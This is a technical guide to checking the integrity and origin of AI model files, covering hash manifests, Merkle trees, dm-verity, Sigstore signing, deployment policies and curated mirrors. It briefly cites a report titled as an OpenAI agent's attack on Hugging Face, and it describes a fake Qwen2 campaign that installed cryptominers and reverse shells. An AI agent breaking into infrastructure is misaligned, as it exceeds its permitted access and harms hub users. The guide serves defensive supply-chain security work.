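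A better source for the known hashes is the organisation's own record. When reviewers approve a model, they hash every file and store the list of hashes separately from the files. If an intruder later changes the files on the hub, the next download will not match the list. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a customer with hashes from June could have checked independently whether a model had changed.

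Reviewers can't detect earlier tampering from hashes they record during the review. If the intruder had already replaced the files, the reviewers would record the hashes of the replacements. To catch that, they need the producer's hashes by another route, such as the producer's own website or a direct message from a known contact. That route helps only if it depends on different accounts and machines from the repository. A checksum file in the same repository is no more independent than the hub page, even if the model card links to it.

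| Source of the expected hash | Transfer error | Change on internal storage | Change on the hub after review | Change on the hub before review | Poisoned as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub page, read at download | Found | Found, if the file is hashed again | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Own record from the review | Found | Found, if the file is hashed again | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Producer, by a separate route | Found | Found, if the file is hashed again | Found | Found | Missed |

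The table assumes that an attacker on the hub also changes the displayed hashes, and that the separate route is sound. An organisation also has to protect its own manifest. If the manifest is in the same writable folder as the model, anyone who can replace the weights can also replace the expected hash.

### What the download tools check

When Hugging Face's Python library fetches a large file by ordinary web download, one of its two methods, it checks the file's size. The older source code raises an error if the number of bytes is wrong and suggests that network problems are the usual cause. The release notes of September 2026 still mention only a size check, made when the server supplies the size. Altered weights can easily pass this check because somebody can overwrite numbers in a safetensors file without changing its length.

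Encryption protects a file only between the points where it is encrypted and decrypted, so the lack of a hash check matters more at those points. An attacker who compromises the server can alter the file before it is sent, and one who takes over a company proxy that decrypts the traffic can alter it there.

The other route is Xet, the newer storage system, which splits files into chunks of at most 128 kilobytes and identifies each by its hash. It also gives each file a hash that depends on all its chunk hashes. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that a client can recompute this file hash and compare it with the expected one. However, IETF's *XET* (2026), a draft specification of the protocol, only recommends checking the rebuilt file's hash "when possible". A program can follow the draft and skip the check, so a user who needs the check should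 run it separately.

Since November 2025 the library has had a command for this purpose, `hf cache verify`, which its developers announced in Hugging Face's *github huggingface/huggingface_hub v1.1.0*. It compares local files with the checksums on the hub. In an early draft of the command, Hugging Face (2025) described the steps as listing the remote files, looking for files that exist on only one side, and then hashing each file. A strict check of a pinned version looks like this:

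```
hf cache verify producer/model \
    --revision COMMIT_IDENTIFIER \
    --fail-on-missing-files \
    --fail-on-extra-files
```

Without the last two options, the command prints a warning about a missing or extra file but does not treat it as an error. An automatic deployment that checks only whether the command succeeded would then accept a folder with an added `None.py`. If the user leaves out `--revision`, the command checks the files against the main branch, which may have changed since the download.

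`hf cache verify` can find damaged or altered files in a cache. It gets the expected hashes from the hub, so an organisation that also wants protection from a compromised hub or account has to compare the files with its own manifest.

ModelScope's *Source code for swift.hub.file_download*, a downloader for the Chinese model hub, checks each file's hash automatically if the hub supplies one. According to a comment in the code, no SHA-256 value is available for downloads by commit, so in that version a user who pinned a model to a commit could lose the hash check. inferd checks the hash only if the operator provides an expected value, and otherwise loads the file without checking it.

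### How long it takes to hash 140 gigabytes

Hashing a large model means reading all of it, which takes minutes rather than hours on a fast machine. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models for its customers, published times for a job that includes hashing every byte of a model and also writing a disk image. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 183 gigabytes, took 4 minutes 5 seconds. Kimi K2, at 554 gigabytes, took 13 minutes 25 seconds. Both work out at roughly 0.7 gigabytes a second. Hashing alone should be faster on the same machine, so this is a cautious speed to use for an estimate. For a 140-gigabyte model it gives:

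140 ÷ 0.7 = 200 seconds, or 3 minutes 20 seconds

More processor cores don't speed up the SHA-256 hash of a single file. The function works through the file in 64-byte blocks, and it needs the result of one block before it can process the next. Separate files can be hashed at the same time, though, and large models usually come in shards. Suppose that the 140 gigabytes are in 28 shards of 5 gigabytes each and that eight cores share the work. No core has to hash more than four shards, so the job takes about:

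4 × 5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 29 seconds

This works only if the disk can deliver 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 gigabytes a second. A disk that delivers 0.5 gigabytes a second takes 280 seconds to read the model, however many cores are hashing it.

### Hash trees

An ordinary file hash also has to cover the whole file before it is of any use. A program that wants to read one small part of a 140-gigabyte file can't check that part without reading the rest. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, solves both problems by hashing small blocks separately and then hashing the hashes. With the sizes that Tinfoil uses, the calculation for 140 gigabytes goes as follows:

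1. Divide the data into blocks of 4 kilobytes (4,096 bytes). There are about 34.2 million.
2. Compute a 32-byte hash for each block. These hashes take up about 1.1 gigabytes.
3. Pack the hashes into new 4-kilobyte blocks. Each holds 128 of them, so there are 267,029 new blocks.
4. Hash those blocks and pack the results in the same way. This leaves 2,087 blocks, then 17, and finally one.
5. Hash the last block. The result is the *root hash*, 32 bytes that depend on all 140 gigabytes.

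The upper levels add very little to the first, so the whole tree, with 269,134 blocks, also takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. That is 0.8% of the model's size, the same overhead that Tinfoil measured.

To check one block of the model, a program hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored for it in the block above. It then hashes that block and compares the result with the next level, and so on up to the root hash. This takes five hashes over a total of 20 kilobytes of data. A program can keep checked blocks in memory, which avoids most of the hashing when it reads a file in order. An attacker who changes a block has to find a second preimage at one of the levels, or the computed root hash will not match the known one.

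The root hash differs from the file's SHA-256 hash, even if both are computed with SHA-256. The root hash also depends on the block size and any salt (extra data included in each hash). An organisation that uses hash trees therefore has to record the root hash as a separate expected value.

### Changes between the check and the load

A matching hash verifies the file only as it was when it was hashed. Somebody with write access could replace the file before the library opens it from the same path. Pinning stops the Diffusers race but doesn't help here, because the change happens on local or shared storage.

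inferd's developers have tried two ways of dealing with this. Earlier versions copied the model into a temporary folder that belonged to the service, hashed the copy and loaded the copy. An attacker who changed the original after that could not affect the load. But the method needed room for a second full copy of the model. On WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, the temporary folder is in memory and by default holds half of the memory given to Linux. Google's Gemma models, at several gigabytes each, didn't fit, and the service failed to start.

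Current versions hash the original file and then load it from the same path. The developers estimate that the remaining gap between hashing and loading is microseconds, and they argue that anyone who can rewrite the model file has already compromised the system.

The figure in microseconds is an estimate and covers only the time between the end of hashing and the start of loading. inferd reads the file from beginning to end in one-megabyte pieces, and an attacker can change a piece that it has already read while hashing continues. At 0.7 gigabytes a second, the start of a 5-gigabyte model is exposed for about 7 seconds, and the start of a 140-gigabyte model for 200 seconds. The file may remain vulnerable to changes after loading begins, because inferd's loading library can map it into memory, in which case the operating system reads parts of it from disk only as they are needed.

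The developers' other argument is reasonable for a personal computer, where an attacker who can rewrite the model probably controls the user's account and could also change the expected hash or inferd itself. The argument is much weaker for a company where many machines load models from a shared disk. A person or program may be able to write to that disk without access to the machines that run the models, and a hash check with no gap would stop that attacker.

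The change also shows how easily the loss of such a protection can go unnoticed. Comments in inferd's tests still describe the private copy as closing the gap, although the code no longer makes one. The tests confirm that the service rejects a wrong hash, which it does with or without the copy.

A private copy remains the simplest remedy where there is space for it. The program has to copy the files into a folder that nobody else can write to, and then hash the copy. Some Linux file systems can make a copy that shares its data with the original until one of them changes, so the copy takes up little extra space. For small files, such as the configuration and the chat template, a program can read the file into memory once, then hash and use those same bytes.

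An organisation can also check the model once and then keep it in storage that the machines running it can read but not write to. This protects the files from those machines, including any hostile code that a model runs there. The storage administrators, and anyone who steals their credentials, can still change the files.

### Checking every read

Linux has two features that make the operating system do this check whenever a program reads the data. The one for single files, *fs-verity*, works on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems, according to the Linux kernel documentation. When a program turns it on for a file, the file system builds a hash tree for the file and makes the file read-only. The kernel then checks all reads against the tree.

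The kernel builds fs-verity's hash tree from whatever the file contains, so enabling fs-verity does not show that the file is the right one. An organisation should enable it first, then compare the file with its expected hash, then load it, so that nobody can alter the content after the comparison.

Someone who can write to the folder can still move the protected file away and put an unprotected one there under the same name. The loader can avoid using an unchecked replacement by opening the file once, checking the opened file, and reading the model from it without looking up the name again.

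The second feature, dm-verity, covers a whole disk or disk image. The Linux kernel's *dm-verity* documentation describes it as a read-only layer that checks a device's data with a cryptographic hash. The operator supplies the root hash when setting up the device. If a block doesn't match, a program that tries to read it gets an error instead of the altered data. Android has used dm-verity since 2013 to protect its system files.

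dm-verity is useful for models because the image includes file names and folders. Adding a `None.py`, removing a safetensors file or editing a chat template changes at least one block, so the root hash covers everything a complete manifest would. dm-verity doesn't protect files outside the image, such as the custom Python files that Transformers copies into a cache folder before running them. That folder needs separate protection.

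Tinfoil tested its own product on fast solid-state disks and found that dm-verity's checks made loading a model take about 80% longer when none of it was already in memory. The company says Linux 6.19 improves such reads by roughly 35%. The checks slow the server only when it reads the model from disk, usually once at startup. Once the weights are in the graphics processors' memory, the model runs at full speed, but dm-verity no longer checks them.

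### Checking a model on somebody else's machine

All these checks help the people who run the machine. A customer who uses a model through a provider can't see the provider's disk and has to trust the provider to serve the promised weights. The provider might *quantize* the model (store its numbers with less precision) to save money, or change it by accident.

Tinfoil's Modelwrap combines dm-verity with a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. When an enclave starts, the hardware measures the software in it and signs a report of the result, called an attestation, which a customer can check remotely. The attestation covers only what was present at the start, so it doesn't cover the weights, which the enclave reads from disk afterwards.

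Modelwrap gets around this by including the root hash in the measurement:

1. Tinfoil downloads a model from Hugging Face at a fixed commit and checks it against Hugging Face's checksums.
2. It puts the files, including the configuration, into a read-only disk image. It arranges them in the same way each time, so that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical image.
3. It builds a hash tree for the image and publishes the root hash.
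4. It puts the root hash in the kernel's startup settings. The hardware measures these settings together with the rest of the software.
5. The enclave starts, and the kernel uses dm-verity to check every block of the model as the serving program reads it.

The report therefore contains the root hash of the permitted model and shows that the enclave runs software that rejects anything else. A customer can download the same commit, run the open-source tool Modelwrap on it, and compare the resulting root hash with the one in the report. The customer's program must also check that its encrypted connection leads to the enclave that produced the report. Otherwise a provider could show a genuine report and answer from a different machine.

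Tinfoil designed the system to protect against an attacker who controls the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines on the provider's computer. Such an attacker could wait until the enclave had checked a signature on the weights and then change the data on the disk. With dm-verity, reading the altered block would cause an error. The serving program, vLLM, needs no changes because the kernel checks the data.

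Few customers will rebuild a 554-gigabyte image to check one provider. Most will rely on a root hash computed by Tinfoil or somebody else, so they still need to know where the expected hash came from. But one independent rebuild can serve many customers if they trust the person who did it.

For a private model, the customer doesn't have the weights and so can't compute the root hash. The report can still show that the provider is serving the same model as last week, because a change to the weights would change the root hash. In either case the customer has to trust the maker of the hardware, whose key signs the report.

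## Signatures and records of origin

A user who gets expected hashes from the hub has to trust the hub, and one who gets them from the producer needs a separate route to the producer for every release. If the producer signs each manifest with a private key, the user only has to learn once which key or identity belongs to the producer, and can then check every manifest. Anyone can deliver the files, because nobody can alter the manifest and sign it again without the producer's key.

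*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), goes slightly too far in claiming that signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised distributor alters a model. An intruder on the hub could delete the signature, which works against users who also accept unsigned models. The intruder could also deliver an older release with its genuine signature, bringing back a fault that the producer has since corrected. To rule out both attacks, users have to require a signature and pin the version.

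### What users could check after the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what signatures could add. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that it had verified its own container images and published packages as clean. For public models, it made the weaker claim that it had found no evidence of tampering.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face also found no unauthorised commit, but cautions that such findings have limits. Even if no unauthorised package was released, the intruder may have had write access. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers only the roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July that the company was able to recover.

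Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and look over recent activity on their accounts. Neither step tests a model. What users could test for themselves depended on what they had:

| What the user had | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's name | Look for unexpected commits from 9 to 13 July | A rewritten history, or a change that looked like an ordinary update |
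| A commit identifier from before 9 July | Clone that commit with Git and its large-file extension, which recompute the hashes | Any change before the user recorded the identifier |
| A manifest from before 9 July | Hash the files again | Any change before somebody made the manifest |
| The producer's signature, and the identity to expect | Verify the signature | Misuse of the producer's signing identity |

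A person who first downloaded a model in August had no earlier record to compare it with, so only the signature would have helped. If the producer had used Sigstore, the signing service described below, a public log would also have dated the signature. A June date would have shown that the producer signed those exact hashes before the break-in.

A signature establishes a model's origin only if the producer signed its own copy. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing on an IBM model cloned from Hugging Face. That is fine for showing the commands, but a signature made this way in August 2026 would have covered whatever the hub delivered that month, even if the files had been altered. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

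### The OMS format, layer by layer

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a common format for model signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the format. A producer makes one signature for the whole model and stores it in a separate file, usually `model.sig`.

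Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing them all together because, as Red Hat points out, users could mix files from different releases. An attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, for example, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI argues for storing signatures in a separate file because putting them inside the model would mean adapting every model format.

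`model.sig` has three layers:

1. **The in-toto statement.** in-toto is a framework for recording how people made a piece of software. Its statements link a claim to the files that the claim is about. In OMS, the statement holds the model's manifest.
2. **The DSSE envelope.** DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It packs the statement and the signature together, so that users don't have to keep track of two files.
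3. **The Sigstore bundle.** This outer layer adds what a verifier needs for checking the signature. If the producer signed with an ordinary key, that is the public key or a chain of certificates. If the producer used Sigstore, it is a certificate and an entry from the public log.

The DSSE signature covers slightly more than the statement. The signing program first builds a text that begins like this, where 28 is the length of the type name that follows and 512 the length of the statement:

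```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 512 {"_type": ...
```

The signature covers the whole text, including the document's type, so an attacker can't present the bytes of a validly signed document as another kind of document.

### Signing with a short-lived certificate

Traditionally, a producer creates a private key, keeps it secret for years and signs every release with it. OMS supports this, but the project recommends Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works for models:

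1. The producer logs in with an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google, and receives an *identity token*, a signed confirmation of who has logged in. An automatic training process can obtain a token in its own name.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, called Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
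4. The program signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove any.
6. Rekor returns the time of the entry and a *proof of inclusion*, and the program writes both into `model.sig`.

If a user verifies the model a year later, the certificate will have expired. The signature can still be verified because the log entry shows that it existed while the certificate was valid.

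The proof of inclusion uses a hash tree like dm-verity's, but with two branches at each step. The log signs the root hash. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier combines these with the entry's hash until it reaches the root. In a log of a billion entries, the proof takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. It fits in the signature file, so the verifier doesn't need to contact the log.

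Monitoring the log lets a company detect that a rogue insider has released models in its name, but does not prevent the release, although Sigstore's announcement suggests that it does. An insider who obtains a valid certificate can sign anything, and the entry stays unnoticed unless somebody at the company regularly looks for signatures that it did not plan.

| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
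| What the producer has to protect | The private key, for years | The account or automatic process that obtains certificates |
| What a thief can do | Sign until users stop trusting the key | Sign until the producer regains control of the account |
| Public record of signatures | None | Yes, including the signer's identity |
| Network access for signing | Not needed | Needed |
| Whom the user has to trust | Whoever supplied the public key | The identity provider, the certificate authority and the log |

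CoSAI prefers short-lived certificates because long-lived keys can leak. Its example, the SolarWinds attack discovered in 2020, fits this argument poorly because the attackers planted a backdoor in the company's build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Sigstore would have issued a certificate to the same build process.

Some producers still have good reasons to use their own keys. A company may not want to disclose in a public log when it finishes a model, or its signing machine may have no internet access. OMS also works with a private Sigstore installation, so a company can use short-lived certificates without the public log.

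### Verifying a model with three files

Real models are too large for a worked example, so suppose that each file holds only a few characters. Anyone can reproduce these SHA-256 hashes, given here by their first eight characters:

| File | Content | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `{}` | `44136fa3` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `abc` | `ba7816bf` |
| `model.safetensors` | `hello world` | `b94d27b9` |

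The producer signs the folder with Sigstore as release@producer.example, using a GitHub login. A user verifies it with this command:

```
model_signing verify sigstore model \
    --signature model.sig \
    --identity release@producer.example \
    --identity_provider https://github.com/login/oauth
```

The program checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate contains the expected identity and provider, and that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the manifest. Then it hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. All three match, so the program reports success.

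Suppose somebody changes one byte of the weights, so that they now read `Hello world`. The file's hash is now `64ec88ca`, which doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails. When the tester in Red Hat's demonstration deletes `config.json`, the error message is "Signature mismatch". That wording is slightly misleading, because the signature on the manifest is still valid, but the files no longer match what the producer signed.

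If someone adds the `None.py` file from the Diffusers attack to the folder, a check of the whole folder fails because the manifest doesn't list that file. CoSAI notes that users can also verify only the files they need, which saves time when a repository holds the same weights in several formats. Checking only some files is safe only if the loader can't access the others, for example because the program copies the verified files into an empty folder.

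Suppose an attacker changes a model's weights, makes a new manifest and signs it with Sigstore as release@producer-models.example. The certificate is genuine, the log entry exists and every hash matches. Verification fails only because the user told the verifier to expect a different identity. A user who copied the identity from the attacker's page, or from the signature file itself, would see "Verification succeeded".

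To verify a model signed with an ordinary key, users need a trusted copy of the public key that they obtained separately from the signature bundle. The bundle can contain the public key, but an attacker who replaces the signature will replace that key too.

The command includes the provider as well as the email address because another provider might let somebody register the address without checking that they own it. Sigstore's Python library compares identities character by character, so capitalization matters too. IBM's verification instructions for its Granite models give the signer's address in lower case in the text and with capitals in the command, so at most one of the two spellings will match a certificate.

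### What ignored paths leave unprotected

IBM's command makes the verifier skip `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which belong to Git rather than to the model. The `.git` folder differs from one machine to the next, so including it would make verification fail.

Anyone who can write to the folder can change these files without causing an error, though. The `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts Git runs at certain moments, and settings that name other programs to run. Cloning doesn't copy hooks, so an intruder on the hub couldn't deliver one this way, but an intruder on a shared disk could plant one that might run the next time somebody used Git in that folder. The simplest protection is to delete `.git` before verifying the model, and then to verify without ignoring that folder. Red Hat's demonstration does the same before signing.

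Longer lists of exceptions are more dangerous. If a team ignores a folder of custom Python code because the code changes often, an attacker can replace that code and the model will still pass verification. A path is safe to ignore only if nothing that loads the model reads it.

Users can also cause a failure by accident. IBM asks them to fetch the large files with Git's extension first, because otherwise the folder contains pointer files instead of the weights.

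### Verifying without a network

A machine without internet access can verify a Sigstore signature if somebody has copied the following to it:

- the model and its `model.sig`, which already includes the certificate and the proof of inclusion;
- the expected identity and provider;
- Sigstore's *trust root*, a file with the certificates of its certificate authority and the public keys of its log;
- the verification program and the packages it depends on.

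The trust root is easy to forget because Sigstore's programs normally download and update it automatically. On an isolated machine, an administrator has to supply a copy and configure the program to use it. If Sigstore later introduces a new log key, the machine will reject newer signatures until it gets a new trust root. It will also keep accepting any key that Sigstore has withdrawn. A team can test its setup by disconnecting a machine and checking that it accepts a good model and rejects an altered one.

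To check a signature made with an ordinary key, the verifier needs only the public key or certificate instead of the trust root. But an isolated machine can't check online whether the producer has revoked a certificate, so somebody has to copy revocation updates onto it too.

### Claims about how a model was made

A signature can cover more than hashes. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, all of them tied to the identity that makes them:

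| Kind of claim | What the signer states | How a user could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has these hashes | Hash the files |
| Provenance | This process made the model from these inputs | Repeat the process, if the inputs are available and the result is the same each time |
| Property | The model has a certain quality, such as a score on a benchmark | Repeat the test |

Users can easily test only integrity claims. Few people can repeat the training of a large model, and many producers keep the training data private. Users therefore have to take most provenance claims on trust, and the signature identifies whom they are trusting. *Position*, a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that producers also use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. This would help users avoid models trained on data that someone has recognised as restricted or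 poisoned.

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. Take a bank that fine-tunes an open model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own documents:

- **Level 1, basic integrity:** The bank signs the finished model. Its machines can tell that nobody has changed the files since.
- **Level 2, signature chaining and lineage:** The bank's signed record also identifies the exact base model, which has a signature from its own producer. If that producer later announces a fault, the bank can find every model it built on the faulty version.
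- **Level 3, structured attestations and policy:** The signed records list the data, the training process and the test results in a form that software can read. A program can refuse any model whose records don't meet the bank's rules.

OMS currently provides the first level. CoSAI's September 2025 paper lists signed provenance as an aim for future releases, and Maruseac and colleagues write that the part of the format for custom information is still to come. Even a bank with software for the second level could often trace a model back no further than its own signature, because the chain ends at the first unsigned model.

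Experience with ordinary software suggests that progress will be slow. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, a widely used provenance framework. The study found that the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says this made NGC the first major hub with signed models. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and users can verify the signature with the same open-source program from the example above.

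NVIDIA uses its own certificate instead of Sigstore's short-lived ones, and tells users to download it from NGC. A user who downloads it again for every model is still trusting the distributor, because an intruder who controlled NGC could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. It is better to download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and reuse it.

The models that NVIDIA shows with a badge include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in NGC, so the signature can show that a copy matches what NVIDIA published. It doesn't show that NVIDIA's copy matches Meta's release.

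IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore, using IBM's own identity provider. It calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

The largest hubs have been slower to adopt model signing. Sigstore's developers designed their library so that Hugging Face and Kaggle could check signatures when a producer uploads a model and show the result on the model's page. In April 2025, Red Hat still described integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. Hugging Face supports signed Git commits, which identify who made a change, but its ordinary download tools don't check them.

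Neither NVIDIA nor IBM says how many models it has signed. Somebody could count the signed models on Hugging Face by scanning its public repositories for signature files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a malware scan on that scale, covering all 3,273,389 public model repositories there. Counting the users who verify signatures would be much harder, because they do so on their own machines and leave no public trace. Downloads of the verification program would be a rough guide at best.

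### Valid signatures on harmful models

An attacker who takes over a producer's account or its automated release process can sign with the producer's identity. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a company known for its image-recognition models. Nesbitt recounts that the company's own release process built the first malicious versions of its Python package, so their attestations were valid and accurate. Checking them would not have stopped a user from installing the malware.

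The attackers later uploaded more versions with a stolen access token. Those versions had no attestations, so investigators could tell them apart from the earlier ones. Requiring an attestation would have protected users from the later versions, which matters because stolen tokens are a common way to publish malware. Nesbitt contrasts this with registries that sign every upload themselves, where a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

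A name or email address used to identify a publisher can also pass to someone else. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, used to store the name of the GitHub project allowed to publish a package instead of the project's permanent ID. Unit 42 found a similar weakness in model names on Hugging Face. If a small producer closes and lets its internet domain expire, whoever registers the domain next can recreate an old email address and might be able to sign with it.

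#### The fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported a campaign in which an attacker passed off malicious repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings. The campaign began in September and involved 31 repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. It targeted people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics processors.

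If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the malicious code ran before the library loaded any weights. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model at all. Its script removed rival cryptocurrency miners and installed its own, which it disguised as a Linux system process and restarted whenever somebody stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, and a later one could break out of a container and take over the server.

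The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from qwen2-tiny. Pluto Security cautions that downloads do not equal infections. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer miners worked or that most ran only briefly. In one case, nine machines that probably belonged to one cluster started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

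Antipov doesn't mention any signatures on the fake models, but the attacker could easily have added them. Anyone with an account at an identity provider can get a Sigstore certificate. The attacker could have registered an address containing "qwen", signed the repository and put the verification command on the model page. Every check in that command would then have passed, because the signature would have correctly recorded that the owner of that address approved the malware.

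A user who accepted models only from approved signers would have rejected all 31 repositories. Approving signers also protects better against new accounts than blocking known attackers. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts from the first wave, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not harmful behaviour in Python code.

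A list of approved signers helps only with models that their producers sign. If Alibaba published Qwen2 without a signature, the user would have no Alibaba signer to approve and would have to rely on the account name. That would have been enough in this campaign, because the account name, MENXIANGYU, has no visible connection with Alibaba or Qwen.

#### False claims and changed copies

A producer can also sign a false claim, such as that a model scored 90% on a safety test. CoSAI accepts this and says that users who discover a false claim can trust the signer less in future. This does little for people who already relied on the claim, though the signature stops the producer from denying that it made the claim. A claim is more credible if it comes from a party with less reason to lie, such as an outside laboratory that ran the test. OMS and similar formats allow this because anybody can sign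 a separate statement about the same model.

Many users run a quantized version of a model that fits on a smaller machine instead of the files the producer signed. They often download it from an account unconnected with the producer. Every weight file differs from the signed one, so the producer's signature can't match.

CoSAI says that whoever changes a model should sign the new version. The signature identifies who quantized a model, but doesn't show whether that person also changed its behaviour. With signature chaining, the signed statement could include the original model's hash and the exact quantization settings. A suspicious user could then repeat the quantization, which takes far less computing power than training. If the software produces identical output each time, a match between the hashes of the two quantized versions would show that nothing else had changed. If the output varies,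 organisations can quantize the signed original themselves and sign the result.

### Enforcing signatures at deployment

Verification that depends on each engineer's memory will sooner or later not happen. CoSAI therefore recommends a deployment policy, a set of written rules that software applies whenever somebody wants to run a model. An entry might look like this, in an invented notation:

```yaml
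model: producer/model
commit: COMMIT_IDENTIFIER
signer: release@producer.example
identity_provider: https://github.com/login/oauth
ignored_paths: []
forbidden_formats: [pickle]
if_unsigned: reject
```

The software compares the signer with the policy, then checks the files, then compares any further claims with the rules. The policy can also contain rules unrelated to the signature, such as CoSAI's example of a ban on pickle files. The ban is useful because a trusted producer can sign a pickle file as easily as a safetensors file.

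The commit recorded in the entry prevents an attacker from supplying an older release in place of the current one. Someone has to update the commit with each new version, which is also a good time to check whether the signer's identity has changed. If it has, the team should confirm the change with the producer through a contact channel it already knows before accepting the new identity.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check catches changes made in internal storage, provided nobody can alter the files between the check and the load. On Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines, an admission controller can refuse to start a program that breaks the rules. Red Hat named this as a possible future use of model signatures. An admission controller that examines only the container will miss a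 model downloaded after the program starts, so the program that loads the model also needs to check it.

The `if_unsigned: reject` line in the policy is difficult to apply, because an organisation that enforced it strictly today would lose access to many of the models it wants to use. If the organisation allows exceptions for particular models, any other model is still rejected if an attacker deletes its signature. A general setting that accepts unsigned models with a warning is much worse, because an attacker can then bypass the check for any model by deleting `model.sig`.

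A better arrangement is for the organisation to sign unsigned models itself. Its reviewers examine a pinned commit, make the manifest and sign it with an identity that belongs to the review team. The signature protects the manifest from anyone who can write to the storage, and the policy can then reject every unsigned model. The signature does not show who made the model or whether somebody tampered with it before the review. The team's signing identity also becomes a valuable target for attackers, so the organisation should require two people to approve each signature and watch for unexpected signatures.

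## Internal mirrors and caches

A review team that signs its own manifests also has to store the files, because a manifest is useless once the producer has deleted the commit it describes. Many organisations already keep downloaded models inside their network, often just to save time and bandwidth. Whether this adds security depends on who decides what gets stored.

### Three ways to store models internally

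A *local cache* fills on demand. If a program tries to load a model that the machine doesn't have, the library downloads it from the hub and keeps a copy for next time.

A *proxy* does the same for a whole organisation. JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases* explains how this works in Artifactory, the company's product for storing software packages. When a developer first requests a package, Artifactory fetches it from the public registry and stores it, and the next developer gets the stored copy. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes the same arrangement for models.

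A *curated mirror* holds only versions that somebody has approved, and a request for anything else fails.

| | Local cache | Proxy | Curated mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a model gets in | First load on the machine | First request by anyone in the organisation | Approval by reviewers |
| Request for a new model | Download from the hub | Download from the hub | Refusal |
| Harmful download | Stays for later loads | Stays, and reaches everyone who asks for it | Gets in only if the reviewers miss it |

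A cache or proxy stores bad downloads as well as good ones. Suppose a developer had requested MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, the fake Qwen2 model with a hidden cryptocurrency miner, through a proxy in September 2026. Hugging Face later removed the account, but the proxy could have kept serving its copy to the developer's colleagues. If the organisation had taken its expected hashes from that download, the copy would have passed every hash check.

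Some organisations use a catalogue that another company curates. Hugging Face (2026) describes one in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. Its selection of Hugging Face models changes weekly. Microsoft stores the weights in its own cloud in advance, and builds and scans the software that runs them. Customers should check what inclusion in such a catalogue means, since Google's green check mark on Vertex AI meant only that a model could run there.

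### Admitting a model to a curated mirror

The procedure should prevent any single account from moving a model all the way from the hub to production. Each step therefore needs its own limit on who can write:

1. **Request.** An engineer names the repository, the commit and the files needed, and explains why. The engineer can write only to the list of requests.
2. **Fetch into quarantine.** A separate machine with internet access downloads the commit, along with any custom code from a second repository. It has no company credentials and no route into the internal network. Its download account is the only one that can write to the quarantine storage, and it loses that permission when the download ends.
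3. **Verification.** A program hashes every file, makes a manifest and compares it with the producer's signature or published hashes, if there are any. It can read the quarantine storage but can write only the manifest and a report.
4. **Inspection.** Reviewers scan the files, read the custom code and run the model on an isolated machine. Smith and Ingram also recommend testing models in isolation before they reach production. The inspectors can write only to their own copy and their report.
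5. **Approval.** Two people sign the manifest. They can write to the record of approvals but not to the model files.
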